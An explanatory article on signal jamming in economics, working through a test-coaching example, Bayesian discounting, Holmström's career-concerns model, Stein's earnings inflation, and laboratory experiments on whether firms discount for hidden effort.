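# Signal jamming: costly manipulation that everyone expects and nobody believes

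## What is signal jamming, and how does it differ from signalling and bluffing?

Signal jamming is economists' term for hidden, costly effort that shifts a measurement other people use to judge something they cannot see. A manager works extra hours so that this year's results look like talent. A company cuts spending that would have paid off later so that this quarter's profit makes the business look healthy. The people who read these numbers generally know that this happens. In the standard models, the effort continues even though these readers subtract the right amount for it and, on average, reach the opinion they would have held without it.

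Coaching for an aptitude test is a simple example of signal jamming. Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same test because the job calls for quick reasoning. Applicants can buy coaching, which takes money and time and raises their scores but doesn't make them better at the job. The employer can't see how much coaching each applicant has had, but she knows roughly how much money and time it takes and how much applicants value the job, so she can work out how much a sensible applicant will buy. If she expects that amount to add 8 points, she reads a score of 112 as 104. She would also take 8 points off the score of someone who had no coaching, which gives applicants a good reason to keep buying it.

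A few symbols make this easier to handle. The hidden quality, θ, is what the employer wants to know: here, the applicant's ability, on the same scale as the test. The score is the measurement, y. Scores also move for reasons that nobody controls, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep, and this part is noise. The manipulation effort, e, is the number of points that coaching really adds. Put together:

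y = θ + e + noise

The employer sees y but not its parts. She doesn't know e, so she relies on the expected effort, ê, which is the number of points she assumes coaching has added. Subtracting ê from the score before drawing any conclusion is called discounting (unrelated to the economic term for preferring to have things sooner). The situation is in equilibrium when the applicant's coaching is the best reply to how the employer reads scores and the employer's assumption about coaching is correct, so that ê equals e. Economists still build on sums of this kind. For example, *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) starts from an assessment whose outcome is ability plus the effect of effort plus noise.

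### How the employer updates her estimate

Before the test the employer already has some idea of the applicant, if only because she knows how able applicants tend to be. Call this prior estimate m. A surprising score should move her away from m, but not all the way to the discounted score, because part of the surprise is probably luck. Her new estimate is

new estimate = m + λ(y − ê − m), where λ = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(noise)).

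The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the discounted score minus what she expected. The weight on the measurement, λ, is the share of that surprise she adds to her earlier estimate, and it lies between 0 and 1. "Var" means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Var(θ) measures how unsure she was about the applicant's ability before the test, and var(noise) measures how much luck affects a score.

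Suppose that m is 100 and that both standard deviations are 10. Both variances are then 100, so λ is 100/200, or 0.5. If the employer sees a score of 112 and expects an inflation of 8, she subtracts the 8 and gets 104, which is 4 points above m. She adds half of that difference to m and estimates the applicant at 102. An employer who didn't know about coaching would estimate 106. A less noisy test would move her estimate further from m. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5, λ would be 0.8 and her estimate would be 103.2; if it had a standard deviation of 20, λ would be 0.2 and her estimate would be 100.8.

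The formula is Bayes' rule when ability and noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Learning*, write the new estimate as an average of the prior estimate and the new signal, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Here the signal is the discounted score, so its share of the total weight is 1/var(noise) divided by the sum of 1/var(θ) and 1/var(noise). Multiplying the top and bottom by both variances gives λ.

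The same rule applies to a series of measurements. *Career Concern and Adverse Selection Models*, Jiang's (2024) lecture slides on managers' careers, describes a labour market in which employers each year subtract the effort they expect from a manager's output and average the remainder with their earlier estimate. As long as talent stays fixed, each new observation counts for less than the one before, so early measurements are the most worth inflating. In the example, the first test cuts the variance of the employer's belief from 100 to 50, so λ would be 50/150, or one third, for a second test and one quarter for a third.

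When ê is correct, e and ê cancel, leaving the employer with θ plus noise, the same information she would have without coaching. She still misjudges most applicants because of luck, but the standard deviation of her error is about 7 points with or without coaching, and her errors do not favour applicants on average. But if she expects 8 points and applicants buy 12, her estimates are too high on average by half of the extra 4 points.

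This makes "jamming" a slightly odd word, because no information is lost in this basic case. The word comes from radio, where a jammer floods a frequency so that a receiver cannot make out the message. In the formula, a radio jammer increases var(noise) and pushes λ towards zero, while the applicant's coaching raises y and leaves λ unchanged.

### Signalling, cheap talk and jamming with the same applicant

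Economists had two well-developed accounts of how one person can influence another's beliefs, signalling and cheap talk. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Signaling Games* (2024), treat both as communication games, in which a sender with private information takes an action and a receiver observes it and responds. The sender's action has costs or benefits of its own in signalling, while in cheap talk only the receiver's response matters. Signal jamming does not fit the description of a communication game very well, since the receiver never observes the sender's action and the sender may have no private information to begin with.

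In signalling, the applicant knows that she is able and wants the employer to know it too, so she takes a hard degree and puts it on her CV. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which founded this line of work, gives a small numerical example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount y of education (Spence's y is schooling, not a test score) costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and it makes neither group more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 she would get without it. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers get the education, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity. Any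 threshold between 1 and 2 would work equally well.

A degree can signal ability only if schooling costs abler people less. As Spence pointed out, everyone would otherwise respond to the wage offers in the same way, and employers would learn nothing from a degree. Employers must also be able to see the degree.

The applicant could instead say that she is very able. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines such talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Able and less able applicants both want the job, so both would say it, and the employer has no reason to listen. More generally, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, states that no equilibrium has informative messages if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is always worthless and the view that it generally resolves everything.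 If the employer has one vacancy that involves a lot of travel and one that involves none, an applicant who says which she prefers is probably telling the truth, because both of them gain from a good match.

A bluffer claims a quality they know they lack. A verbal bluff is cheap talk. Bluffing with actions can be expensive or dangerous, but the bluffer still knows the truth and wants the other side to notice the display.

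With coaching, both of these features can be absent. The employer sees the score but not the coaching. If she could count the hours of coaching, she would subtract exactly what they had added to the score, and the applicant would have paid for nothing. The applicant may also know no more than the employer about her own ability, perhaps because she has never done this kind of work. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (Chen, Waldman and Yin, 2026) describes the two classic models of signal jamming in the same way, with an agent who has no private information and takes an action that others do not observe. An applicant who buys coaching without knowing her ability is not lying about it.

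Little would change if the applicant knew her own ability. In the example, one more point on the score adds λ points to the employer's estimate whether the applicant is brilliant or mediocre. If each point of the estimate is worth the same to both types of applicant, and coaching costs both the same, they buy the same amount. Spence's signal fails in this situation, because the employer would learn nothing about ability from the amount of coaching, even after inferring that amount perfectly.

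Signalling also differs from signal jamming in what the spending achieves. Spence's able workers each spend 0.75 on education that makes them no better at the job, but it lets employers tell the two groups apart. Applicants spend money on coaching too, but the employer ends up knowing no more than she would have without it.

### Where the name comes from

The idea is a few years older than the term. Bengt Holmström set it out in a 1982 essay on managers' careers, republished in 1999 in the version most economists now cite. The structure is the same as above, with work in place of coaching. A manager's output is talent plus effort plus noise. Employers see only the output, and at the start neither side knows the talent. The effort counts as jamming because managers work harder to raise employers' estimate of their talent, and employers allow for that, even though the effort is honest and produces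 real output for the firm.

The name comes from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986). In their model, a newcomer to a market does not yet know whether it can make money there and judges by its first profits, which gives the established firm a reason to lower those profits. They contrast this with earlier theories, in which a firm preys on rivals to signal something about itself. The established firm in their model has no such signal to send, because everyone already knows its characteristics. Rasmusen (1997), in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, explains that the word "jamming" is used because the firm wants to keep information from reaching its rival, whereas a firm that signals wants to convey information.

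In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) borrowed the term "signal jamming" to describe managers inflating current earnings when the stock market expects them to. In his model, managers also know no more than investors about the lasting part of the firm's earnings.

The term has since spread to rather different cases. In Rasmusen's model, the established firm knows the size of the market but its rival does not, and the firm jams the signal by making a large market look small. Rasmusen acknowledged that some economists would rather keep the term for models in which both sides are equally ignorant or the measurement is noisy, but chose to stress the deliberate and costly blocking of information.

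The difference is more than verbal, as an example from Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* shows. A monopolist knows the highest price that customers will pay. A potential rival does not, and would break even on entering only if that price were at least 10 (the scale is arbitrary). In equilibrium the monopolist charges 4 whenever the true figure is between 4 and 16, so a rival who sees a price of 4 can infer only that range. If every value in it is equally likely, the average is 10, so the rival expects no profit from entering and stays out. That inference is correct on average, but if the true figure is 15, the rival has missed a profitable market, which it would have recognized had the monopolist charged 15. Here the jamming does destroy information, through a price that everyone can see.

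Chen and colleagues define signal jamming even more broadly, as any action that distorts the information reaching another party. They study job title inflation, where firms give managerial titles to people in routine jobs. Other employers can then no longer tell from a title who is really a manager, and have to pay for an interview to find out.

In international relations, "signal jamming" can mean something close to bluffing. *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on crises between states, uses the term for any strategy that aims to make inferences imprecise. The typical case is a weak challenger who sometimes escalates a crisis just as a tough one would. In one example, weak and tough challengers are equally common, and all of the tough ones escalate along with a quarter of the weak ones. A defender who sees an escalation then puts the chance of a tough opponent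 at 80 per cent, which makes resisting and giving way look equally good. The weak challenger knows that it is weak and wants the defender to see the escalation. This is not signal jamming in Fudenberg and Tirole's sense, because their established firm has no weakness to hide and its rival does not see what it does.

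## Why does manipulation continue when nobody is fooled?

Applicants in the coaching example buy 8 points of coaching, and the employer subtracts 8 points, forming the same opinion as if nobody had been coached. Applicants still buy coaching because each can change her own score but not the number the employer subtracts from it, since the employer never sees the coaching.

### What one more point is worth

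The derivation needs two more quantities. The stake, v, is what one extra point in the employer's estimate is worth to the applicant, through a better chance of the job or a higher salary. The cost parameter, k, measures how fast coaching becomes expensive, with e points of coaching costing ke²/2. The first point costs very little and each further point costs more than the last, which is roughly how coaching works. An afternoon with a practice paper removes the careless mistakes, but after that another point may take weeks of drilling.

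The applicant doesn't know her own ability or how lucky she will be on the day. Before the test she therefore expects a score of m + e, the average ability plus whatever the coaching adds. With that score, the employer's updating rule gives an average estimate of

m + λ(e − ê),

and the applicant chooses e to make

v × [m + λ(e − ê)] − ke²/2

as large as possible.

One more point of coaching raises the estimate by λ points, which are worth vλ to her. If she has already bought e points, the next one costs about ke. She should keep buying while vλ is larger than ke and stop when the two are equal:

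e* = vλ/k.

The applicant buys the same amount of coaching whether the employer is trusting or suspicious. The employer's assumption, ê, shifts the estimate by the same amount however much coaching she buys, so it doesn't affect whether one more point is worth the money.

The employer knows v, λ and k, so she can do the same sum and set ê equal to e*. The two cancel in the average estimate, which leaves m. For this the applicant has paid k(e*)²/2, or, after substituting for e*,

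(vλ)²/(2k).

In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) shows that when v and k are both 1, the only equilibrium has effort equal to λ.

In the running example λ is 0.5. Suppose v is 8 (in hundreds of pounds) and k is 0.5. One more point of coaching is then worth 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the applicant, so she buys 4/0.5 = 8 points, which cost her 0.5 × 64/2 = 16. The employer subtracts 8 points and rates applicants at 100 on average, the same as if coaching didn't exist.

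Now suppose that one applicant stops buying coaching while the employer still subtracts 8 points. The employer adjusts her average score of 100 to 92 and arrives at an estimate of 96. The 4 points she loses in the estimate are worth 32 to her, but she saves only 16. Halving her coaching to 4 points also leaves her worse off, because she saves 12 but loses 16. If she buys 12 points, more than the employer expects, she gains 16 from a higher estimate but pays an extra 20.

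People still have a reason to manipulate when nobody is fooled, because a little more manipulation would still change what others believe. Stein wrote his model of corporate earnings against the opposite view, which he found to be common among academic economists. He called it a fallacy to say that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying". The mistake is to confuse the total effect of manipulation with the effect of adding a little more. All 8 points of coaching together gain the applicant nothing compared with a world without coaching. But when she chooses how much coaching to buy, the way the employer interprets scores is already fixed, so each extra point still raises the employer's estimate by half a point.

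### Why a promise to stop is not believed

The applicant would be 16 better off if she bought no coaching and the employer subtracted nothing, and the employer would know just as much about her. Why don't they agree to this?

Suppose the applicant promises not to buy coaching, and the employer believes her and sets ê to 0. If the applicant buys 8 points anyway, the average estimate rises to 104. The increase is worth 32 to her and the coaching costs 16, so she gains 16 by breaking the promise. The employer can work this out before the test, so the promise is cheap talk and the employer ignores it. If the employer half believed the promise and subtracted 4, the applicant would still buy 8 points, and her estimate would be 2 points too high on average. The employer's assumption matches what the applicant does only when the employer subtracts 8.

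The table below shows the four combinations. The first number in each cell is the applicant's payoff minus what she would get if the employer rated her at 100 and she bought no coaching.

| | Employer subtracts 0 | Employer subtracts 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant buys no coaching | 0; estimate right on average | −32; estimate 4 points too low |
| Applicant buys 8 points | +16; estimate 4 points too high | −16; estimate right on average |

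Stein compared managers and the stock market to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. In Stein's version, the good outcome is that managers don't inflate earnings and investors don't assume that they do. This outcome isn't stable, because if investors trusted reported earnings, managers would gain by inflating them.

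The comparison is exact for the applicant. Buying coaching leaves her 16 better off in either column of the table, and she ends up at −16 when she could have had 0. The comparison fits the employer much less well, because she only wants a correct estimate and so has no temptation to resist. Her estimate is correct on average in both the top left and bottom right cells. She is also no worse off in equilibrium than she would be without coaching, so the whole loss falls on the applicant. More accurately, the applicant has a problem with her own future conduct, and she would pay up to 16 for a way to commit, in view of the employer, to not buying coaching.

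The argument above holds even for a single applicant and a single employer, so it doesn't depend on rivalry between applicants. If many applicants competed for one vacancy, each would have a second reason to buy coaching, to get ahead of the others, and that contest would look much more like a true prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a better test attracts more coaching

Since e* = vλ/k, anything that makes the employer give more weight to the score also makes applicants spend more on it. Reducing the noise in the test has this effect. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*, explains that when chance plays a smaller part in performance, the market is more likely to attribute any given improvement to ability, which makes the improvement more tempting to fake. Here are the figures for the example, with the uncertainty about ability held at a standard deviation of 10.

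| Standard deviation of the noise | λ | Coaching bought | Cost to the applicant | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 41.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 8.9 |

Coaching rises in proportion to λ, and its cost rises with λ². Going from the noisiest test to the most precise one halves the employer's typical error but multiplies the applicant's coaching bill by sixteen. Coaching and its cost also rise if the employer starts out less sure about ability, as she is with newcomers.

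Whether better information has this effect depends on what the information is about. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, compare two additions to what the market already observes. If the market learns something about the noise, for example that the applicant was ill on the day of the test, effort rises because this amounts to having a more precise test. If the market instead gets a separate indication of talent that effort can't influence, effort falls because the market relies less on the score.

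Suppose the employer also holds an interview that coaching can't affect and that is as noisy as the test. She now has three equally reliable pieces of information, her prior estimate, the test and the interview, and she gives each a weight of one third. The applicant buys 8 × (1/3)/0.5, or about 5.3 points of coaching, and pays about 7 instead of 16. The employer's typical error falls from 7.1 points to 5.8.

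Dewatripont and colleagues also found a case where cruder measurement produces more effort. A student's ability is 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely. Studying adds 1 to her grade, but she will do it only if it raises employers' estimate of her ability by enough on average, where the threshold is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If employers see the exact grade and don't expect her to study, an extra mark changes their estimate only when her ability is 0 and they take her for a 1. The average gain is 1/3, so she doesn't study. Suppose instead that employers see only whether she passed, and the pass mark is 1. If they expect students to study, they expect everyone to pass, and they assume a student who passes has the average ability of 2. A student who doesn't study has a one in three chance of failing and being taken for a 0. That would lower their estimate by 2/3 on average, so she studies. This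 result depends on the lumpy distribution of ability. With bell-shaped distributions of ability and noise, exact grades produce more effort than pass or fail.

### Effort over a whole career

The coaching example has one test, but *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models a manager's career, in which each year's output is another test. Employers discount each result for expected effort, as in the coaching example. They compete for the manager and pay a salary in advance, with no bonus for results. The salary equals the output they expect, which is their current estimate of the manager's talent plus the effort they think the manager will make.

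In this model, the manager works hard this year only because good output raises the salary in later years. If employers already knew the manager's talent, or if the career lasted only one year, the manager would do nothing.

Holmström was examining the economist Eugene Fama's 1980 argument that concern for reputation would often make managers work properly, even without contracts that reward results. He found something like a rat race instead. The manager can't fool the market, but still has to supply the effort that employers expect, because anything less would make them underestimate the manager's talent. The amount of effort depends on whether talent stays fixed.

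Take fixed talent first, with the same variances as in the test example. An extra unit of output in the first year raises the employers' estimate by 1/2 for the second year. For the third year it raises it by 1/3, for the fourth by 1/4 and so on, as the first year becomes one observation among many. The salary rises by the same amounts. How much the manager values these later gains depends on patience, δ, which is what a pound next year is worth today. If δ is 0.9 and the career has no fixed end, the extra unit is worth

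0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + … ≈ 1.56

in the first year. The same sum comes to about 1.23 for an extra unit in the second year, 0.90 in the fourth and 0.53 in the tenth, and it goes on falling towards zero. By then employers know the talent so well that one more good year hardly changes their opinion.

Effort in this model produces real output, so there is a right amount of it. Each unit of output is worth 1, so the manager should work until producing one more unit would cost 1 in effort. By that standard, the manager in the example works too hard for the first three years and too little after that. Acemoglu finds the same pattern in sufficiently long careers of fixed length, and invites his students to compare assistant professors with tenured ones. In a three-year career, the figures would be 0.72, 0.30 and 0, so the manager would never work hard enough.

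Talent may also drift, as skills go out of date or a change in the business suits one manager better than another. Suppose each year adds a random change to talent with a variance of 50, while the noise in output keeps its variance of 100. Employers begin a year with a variance of 100 in their belief about the manager's talent. Seeing the year's output cuts this to 50, the drift adds 50, and they start the next year as unsure as before. Because employers always remain uncertain, the manager always has a reason to try to influence their belief.

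Holmström describes this steady state with two quantities. The first, r, is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise. The second, μ*, is the weight that employers leave on their old estimate each year, so that 1 − μ* is the weight on the measurement, λ. He shows that

μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r).

In the example r is 50/100 = 0.5, so μ* is 1 + 0.25 − √(0.0625 + 0.5) = 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5.

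An extra unit of output this year raises next year's estimate by 1 − μ*. Employers then keep a share μ* of that for the following year, μ* of what remains for the year after, and so on. Adding up these gains and allowing for patience gives the value of an extra unit of output. Holmström writes a for effort and g(a) for its cost, so g′(a) is the cost of one more unit, and the manager stops where

g′(a*) = δ(1 − μ*)/(1 − δμ*).

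With r = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The manager stops when another unit of effort would cost 0.82, although it would still produce a unit worth 1. Effort is too low, but it no longer falls toward zero. A manager who starts less well known than in the steady state will work harder at first and then settle to this level.

The figure depends heavily on the manager's patience. If δ were 0.5, it would be only 0.33. If δ were 1, it would be exactly 1, and the manager would do the right amount of work throughout the career. This is because the yearly gains from an extra unit, (1 − μ*) + (1 − μ*)μ* + (1 − μ*)(μ*)² + …, always add up to 1. Employers eventually credit the manager with everything produced, and a perfectly patient manager doesn't mind waiting for it. Fama was right in this case. But Holmström noticed that the result is oddly fragile, because it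 holds with even a tiny amount of drift, while without drift effort dwindles to nothing even if the manager is perfectly patient.

More precise measurement raises effort in this version too, though by much less than in the one-off test. The figure rises from 0.82 to 0.87 when the noise has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, and falls to 0.73 when the standard deviation is 20. The effect is smaller because noise in a long career mostly delays the reward for a higher score, whereas in a single test it eliminates part of the reward. An impatient manager values a delayed reward less, but still values it.

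### Useful work and pure manipulation

The manager and the applicant face the same incentive, but the manager's effort also produces something useful. Holmström could therefore ask whether the manager works enough, while the right amount of coaching is zero. Suppose each point of the applicant's effort were worth p to somebody, apart from its effect on the employer's opinion. She would still choose 8 points at a cost of 16. If p were 4, those points would be worth 32, and 8 would be the right number. If p were 2, they would be worth 16, which equals their cost. With coaching that teaches nothing but the test, p is 0 and the whole 16 is wasted. Holmström made the same point about schooling in the extreme case where it adds nothing to productivity. Students would still work hard for better grades, and society would gain nothing from it.

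When effort is useful, the people making it and the people benefiting from it prefer different measurements. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) studies an organization that decides how to turn its employees' output into ratings for the labour market. As in the coaching example, the market allows for the effort it expects, so an employee's average wage is the same under every rating system. Employees therefore prefer a system under which they work less, while the organization wants the one that makes them work hardest. In Yildirim's model, organizations favour confidential ratings, which each employee's own market sees separately, and employees favour public ones.

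Most jobs allow both real work and manipulation. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) describes an agent who can raise measured performance through either the main task or manipulation, which has no value to the employer. Measured performance is the sum of the two efforts. Here the employer pays for it directly and chooses the rate, α per unit. Suppose a unit of real work is worth 1 to her, and each activity costs the agent half the square of the effort put into it. The agent then puts α into work and another α into manipulation. The work produces α and the two efforts together cost α², so the joint gain is α − α². When α is 1, the cost of manipulation cancels the entire gain from work. The best rate is one half. Half of the measured performance the employer pays for is still worthless, but a lower rate would reduce the gain from real work by more than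 it reduced the cost of manipulation.

An employer who pays by the unit can weaken the incentive by lowering α. In the career model and the coaching example, nobody sets the strength of the incentive. It depends on λ, which reflects how much a sensible observer can learn from the measurement, and on how much the agent cares about the result.

In Stein's model, the waste can be large because investors take part of any surprise in this year's profit as a sign of higher profits in every later year. Managers can raise this year's profit by giving up investments that outsiders can't see, such as the time it takes to win a client's loyalty. Suppose that investors require a return of 10 per cent and carry half of a surprise into their forecasts, and that managers sell 2 per cent of their shares each year. An extra pound of profit today then adds 50 pence to the forecast for each future year, which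 is worth £5 today at 10 per cent. Managers gain 10 pence of that on the 2 per cent of shares they sell. Put into Stein's formula, these figures imply that managers will give up about £1.23 next year to show £1 more now. They therefore turn down hidden investments that would have returned 15 or 20 per cent, even though investors expect this and price the shares correctly.

### What the result takes for granted

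To subtract the right number, the employer needs to know the applicant's stakes, v, and costs, k, as well as her own λ. Economists usually assume that she does; Yildirim, for instance, makes the cost parameter public knowledge. If applicants differ in ways that the employer can't see, she can at best subtract an average, and some of them will benefit. The derivation also assumes that every extra point in the estimate is worth the same v. Where a single cut-off decides the outcome, as with the pass mark above, the value of another point depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off.

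Effort has to be additive, meaning that a point of coaching adds one point to any applicant's score, strong or weak. The employer can then subtract its effect, and λ stays the same however much coaching she expects. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that there may be more than one equilibrium if effort and talent reinforce each other. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2025) explains how this happens, using a model in which a worker's project either succeeds or fails and effort can make the result reveal more about the worker's ability.

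For example, say that a project succeeds 20 per cent of the time if the worker does nothing, whatever the worker's ability. With effort, an able worker succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a less able one 40 per cent. If the two types are equally common and the market expects effort, a success raises the chance that the worker is able from one half to two thirds, and a failure lowers it to one quarter. The worker then has a reputation to protect and may well find effort worthwhile. If the market expects no effort, it learns nothing from the result, so the worker has no reason to try. Either expectation can therefore prove correct, and the market can't work out which one will from the worker's costs and stakes alone.

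The cost of each extra point has to rise smoothly from almost nothing, which guarantees that some manipulation is always worthwhile and that it stops somewhere. If coaching cost a flat 3 per point, the applicant in the example would never stop buying, because each point gains her 4. At a flat 5, she would buy none. An entry fee can prevent manipulation altogether. Coaching leaves her at most 16 better off, so if the school charged 20 to enrol, on top of the cost of each point, she would stay away, and the employer would be right to subtract nothing.

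Finally, the observer has to reason correctly and subtract all 8 points. The applicant has much less to work out. She only needs to know how much a higher score would help her, not what the employer assumes, because ê drops out of her calculation. An employer might also learn the right number from experience, if she noticed that her hires kept turning out about 8 points less able than their undiscounted scores had suggested. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether real observers subtract enough.

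## Do people and companies behave as the model says?

Signal jamming is hard to test with data from real careers. A researcher can find out what a manager earned and how the firm did, but seldom knows what employers had seen when they made their offers, and never knows the manager's true ability. In a laboratory, the researcher sets each participant's ability, decides who sees what, and can compare every wage with that ability. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, ran such an experiment, based on a simplified version of Holmström's model.

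### An experiment in which effort is pure waste

Koch and colleagues recruited 84 students in Bonn and London and put them into groups of three managers and four firms. The instructions called them only A-participants and B-participants, so that students would not bring in ideas about real jobs. Each group played 12 rounds. In every round the computer gave each manager an ability, a whole number from 0 to 19 with equal chances, without telling the manager what it was. The manager then chose an effort, also from 0 to 19. One point of effort cost 0.26, 5 points cost 1.80, 12 points cost 6.84 and 19 points cost 18.43. The manager's result was the sum of ability and effort. The four firms then made wage offers to each manager, who could accept one of them. A firm that hired a manager earned that manager's ability minus the wage, so it gained nothing from the manager's effort.

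In half of the groups, firms saw only the results. In the other half, they saw each manager's ability as well.

When firms can see ability, competition should push the wage up to it. Effort can't affect the wage, so managers should make none. When firms see only the result, the logic of the coaching example applies. The game involves no luck, so a firm that knows how much effort to expect can subtract it and find the manager's exact ability. The weight on the measurement, λ, is therefore 1. An extra point of effort then adds a full point to the wage, and a manager should keep adding effort until the next point would cost more than 1. The twelfth point costs 0.91 and the thirteenth costs 1.10. Managers should therefore choose 12, firms should subtract 12, and each manager should end up 6.84 poorer without earning a higher wage.

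The figure of 12 needs one more assumption, because ability in this game has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose firms expect an effort of 2. Results should then lie between 2 and 21. A result of 22 is possible only if the manager's effort was higher than expected, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what firms should infer about ability. The manager could have an ability of 19 and an effort of 3, or an ability of 3 and an effort of 19. Assume that firms infer an ability of 7 from a result of 22, and raise that estimate by one for each further point.

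That is just enough to hold effort at 2. A manager who raises it to 3 looks one point better at 19 of the 20 possible abilities. But if the manager's ability is 19, the result is 22 and firms judge the ability to be 7, which is 12 points worse. The average gain is (19 − 12)/20 = 0.35, slightly less than the 0.36 that the extra point of effort costs. Suspicious beliefs of this kind can support any effort from 0 to 12 as an equilibrium. If firms instead take a surprisingly high result as a sign of the highest ability and a surprisingly low one as a sign of the lowest, which seems more natural, the only equilibrium effort is 12.

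### What the managers and firms did

| | Ability hidden from firms | Ability revealed to firms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort | 12 (from 0 to 12 without the assumption about surprising results) | 0 |
| Average effort | 6.96 | 4.17 |
| Share of choices that were zero | 17% | 40% |
| Rise in wage offers per point of ability | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Rise in wage offers per point of effort | 0.43 | 0.02 |

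In all 12 rounds, managers made more effort when firms couldn't see their ability. Wage offers also followed the predicted pattern. Firms that saw only the result paid about the same for a point of effort as for a point of ability, since they couldn't tell the two apart, while firms that saw ability paid nothing for effort.

Managers whose ability was on display had no reason to make any effort, yet their average was 4.17, as the right-hand column shows. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes, which can only raise the average when the right answer is zero. These managers made some effort in 129 cases but lost money on the round in only 11 of them, so they had little reason to reconsider, though their average effort did fall to around 3 by the end. The difference between the two columns, about 2.8 points, is therefore a fairer measure of signal jamming than the full 6.96. The true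 figure is probably a little higher, since managers with hidden ability could err in both directions.

Managers with hidden ability stopped so far short of 12 mostly because firms didn't reward effort at the full rate. Managers chose different levels of effort, so a firm could not subtract one number and be sure that the remainder was ability. To the firm, these differences in effort work just like noise. The variance of ability in this game is about 33 and the variance of the efforts managers chose was about 24, so by the formula for λ a sensible firm would adjust its estimate by 33/57, or 0.58, of any surprise. Firms' two highest offers, the ones that matter to a manager, rose by only 0.47 for each point of effort. The fifth point cost a manager 0.46 and the sixth cost 0.53, so the best effort given these offers was 5. Managers went about 2 points beyond this, which cost them little.

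To find out what the players believed, the researchers asked each firm after the eighth round what average ability it would expect behind each possible result from 0 to 38. They asked managers to guess the firms' answers. Nobody was paid for accuracy, yet fewer than 3 per cent of the answers were impossible (such as an ability of 5 behind a result of 2). The managers' guesses were close to the firms' answers, which were close to the true average abilities. A manager who acted on their own guesses would have chosen an effort of about 6, close to what managers did choose.

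So the firms subtracted roughly the right amount, but they don't seem to have done it by working out the equilibrium. When the researchers asked them how much effort managers made on average, the typical answer was 9.38, well above the true 6.96. Firms also subtracted more from high results than from low ones, which makes sense if some managers try hard and others don't, since a result of 30 can't come from a manager who made no effort.

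Even so, firms that won a manager tended to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Four firms estimate the same ability and the most optimistic one wins, so the winning estimate is usually too high even when the four are right on average. A firm can protect itself only by bidding less than its own estimate. The overpayment in this experiment was mild. Firms lost an average of 0.79 per round, excluding two players who went bankrupt and a few rounds of wild bidding (with these included, the loss was 3.26). But it was enough to make one prediction fail. Managers with hidden ability should have earned less than the others by the cost of their effort, but they earned slightly more, 10.77 per round against 9.89, a difference small enough to be chance.

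Firms learned much faster than managers, because they lost points when they made mistakes. When firms could see a manager's ability, those that bid more than the manager was worth lost 16 points on average in that round, and such bids soon became rare. When ability was hidden, 77 per cent of the wages that managers accepted in the first six rounds brought the firm a loss, compared with 36 per cent in the last six. An observer who loses points for each error and learns the truth after every round can evidently learn to discount for manipulation within about an hour, but few employers or investors get feedback that quick or clear.

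### When effort is useful and visible

An earlier experiment, Irlenbusch and Sliwka's *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (2003, final version 2006), found the opposite. It used the same range of abilities, efforts and costs, with 112 students in Erfurt, but differed in two ways. Firms benefited from the manager's effort as well as ability, and each round had two periods, so firms hired managers, saw the first results, and then bid for the managers again.

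As before, managers who care only about their own money should choose an effort of 12 in the first period if their ability stays hidden and 0 if firms will see it. They should exert no effort in the second period, when there are no more wages to win. In the published figures, which Koch and colleagues quote, first-period effort averaged 3.56 with hidden ability and 5.50 with revealed ability.

Irlenbusch and Sliwka traced this to a motive that Holmström's model leaves out. Many people repay a generous wage with hard work even when they gain nothing by it. In the second period, managers still made an effort of about 2.5 with hidden ability and 3.1 with revealed ability, and the better paid among them did more. A firm therefore wants a manager who is willing as well as able. Firms that could see ability could have predicted a selfish manager's output from that alone, but they still raised their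 second-period offers by about 0.3 for each point of first-period effort because they were paying for evidence of willingness. When firms saw only total output, they might mistake a hard worker for a talented one, and a manager who had made little effort could blame low ability.

Effort in the revealed version is therefore close to signalling, because the firm can see it and learn from it something that only the manager knew. Irlenbusch and Sliwka concluded that people find it more natural to show willingness to work than to feign high ability, and that openness strengthens career incentives. Koch and colleagues replied with an experiment in which effort was worthless to the firm, so managers had nothing to give in return for a good wage. The ranking of the two conditions reversed.

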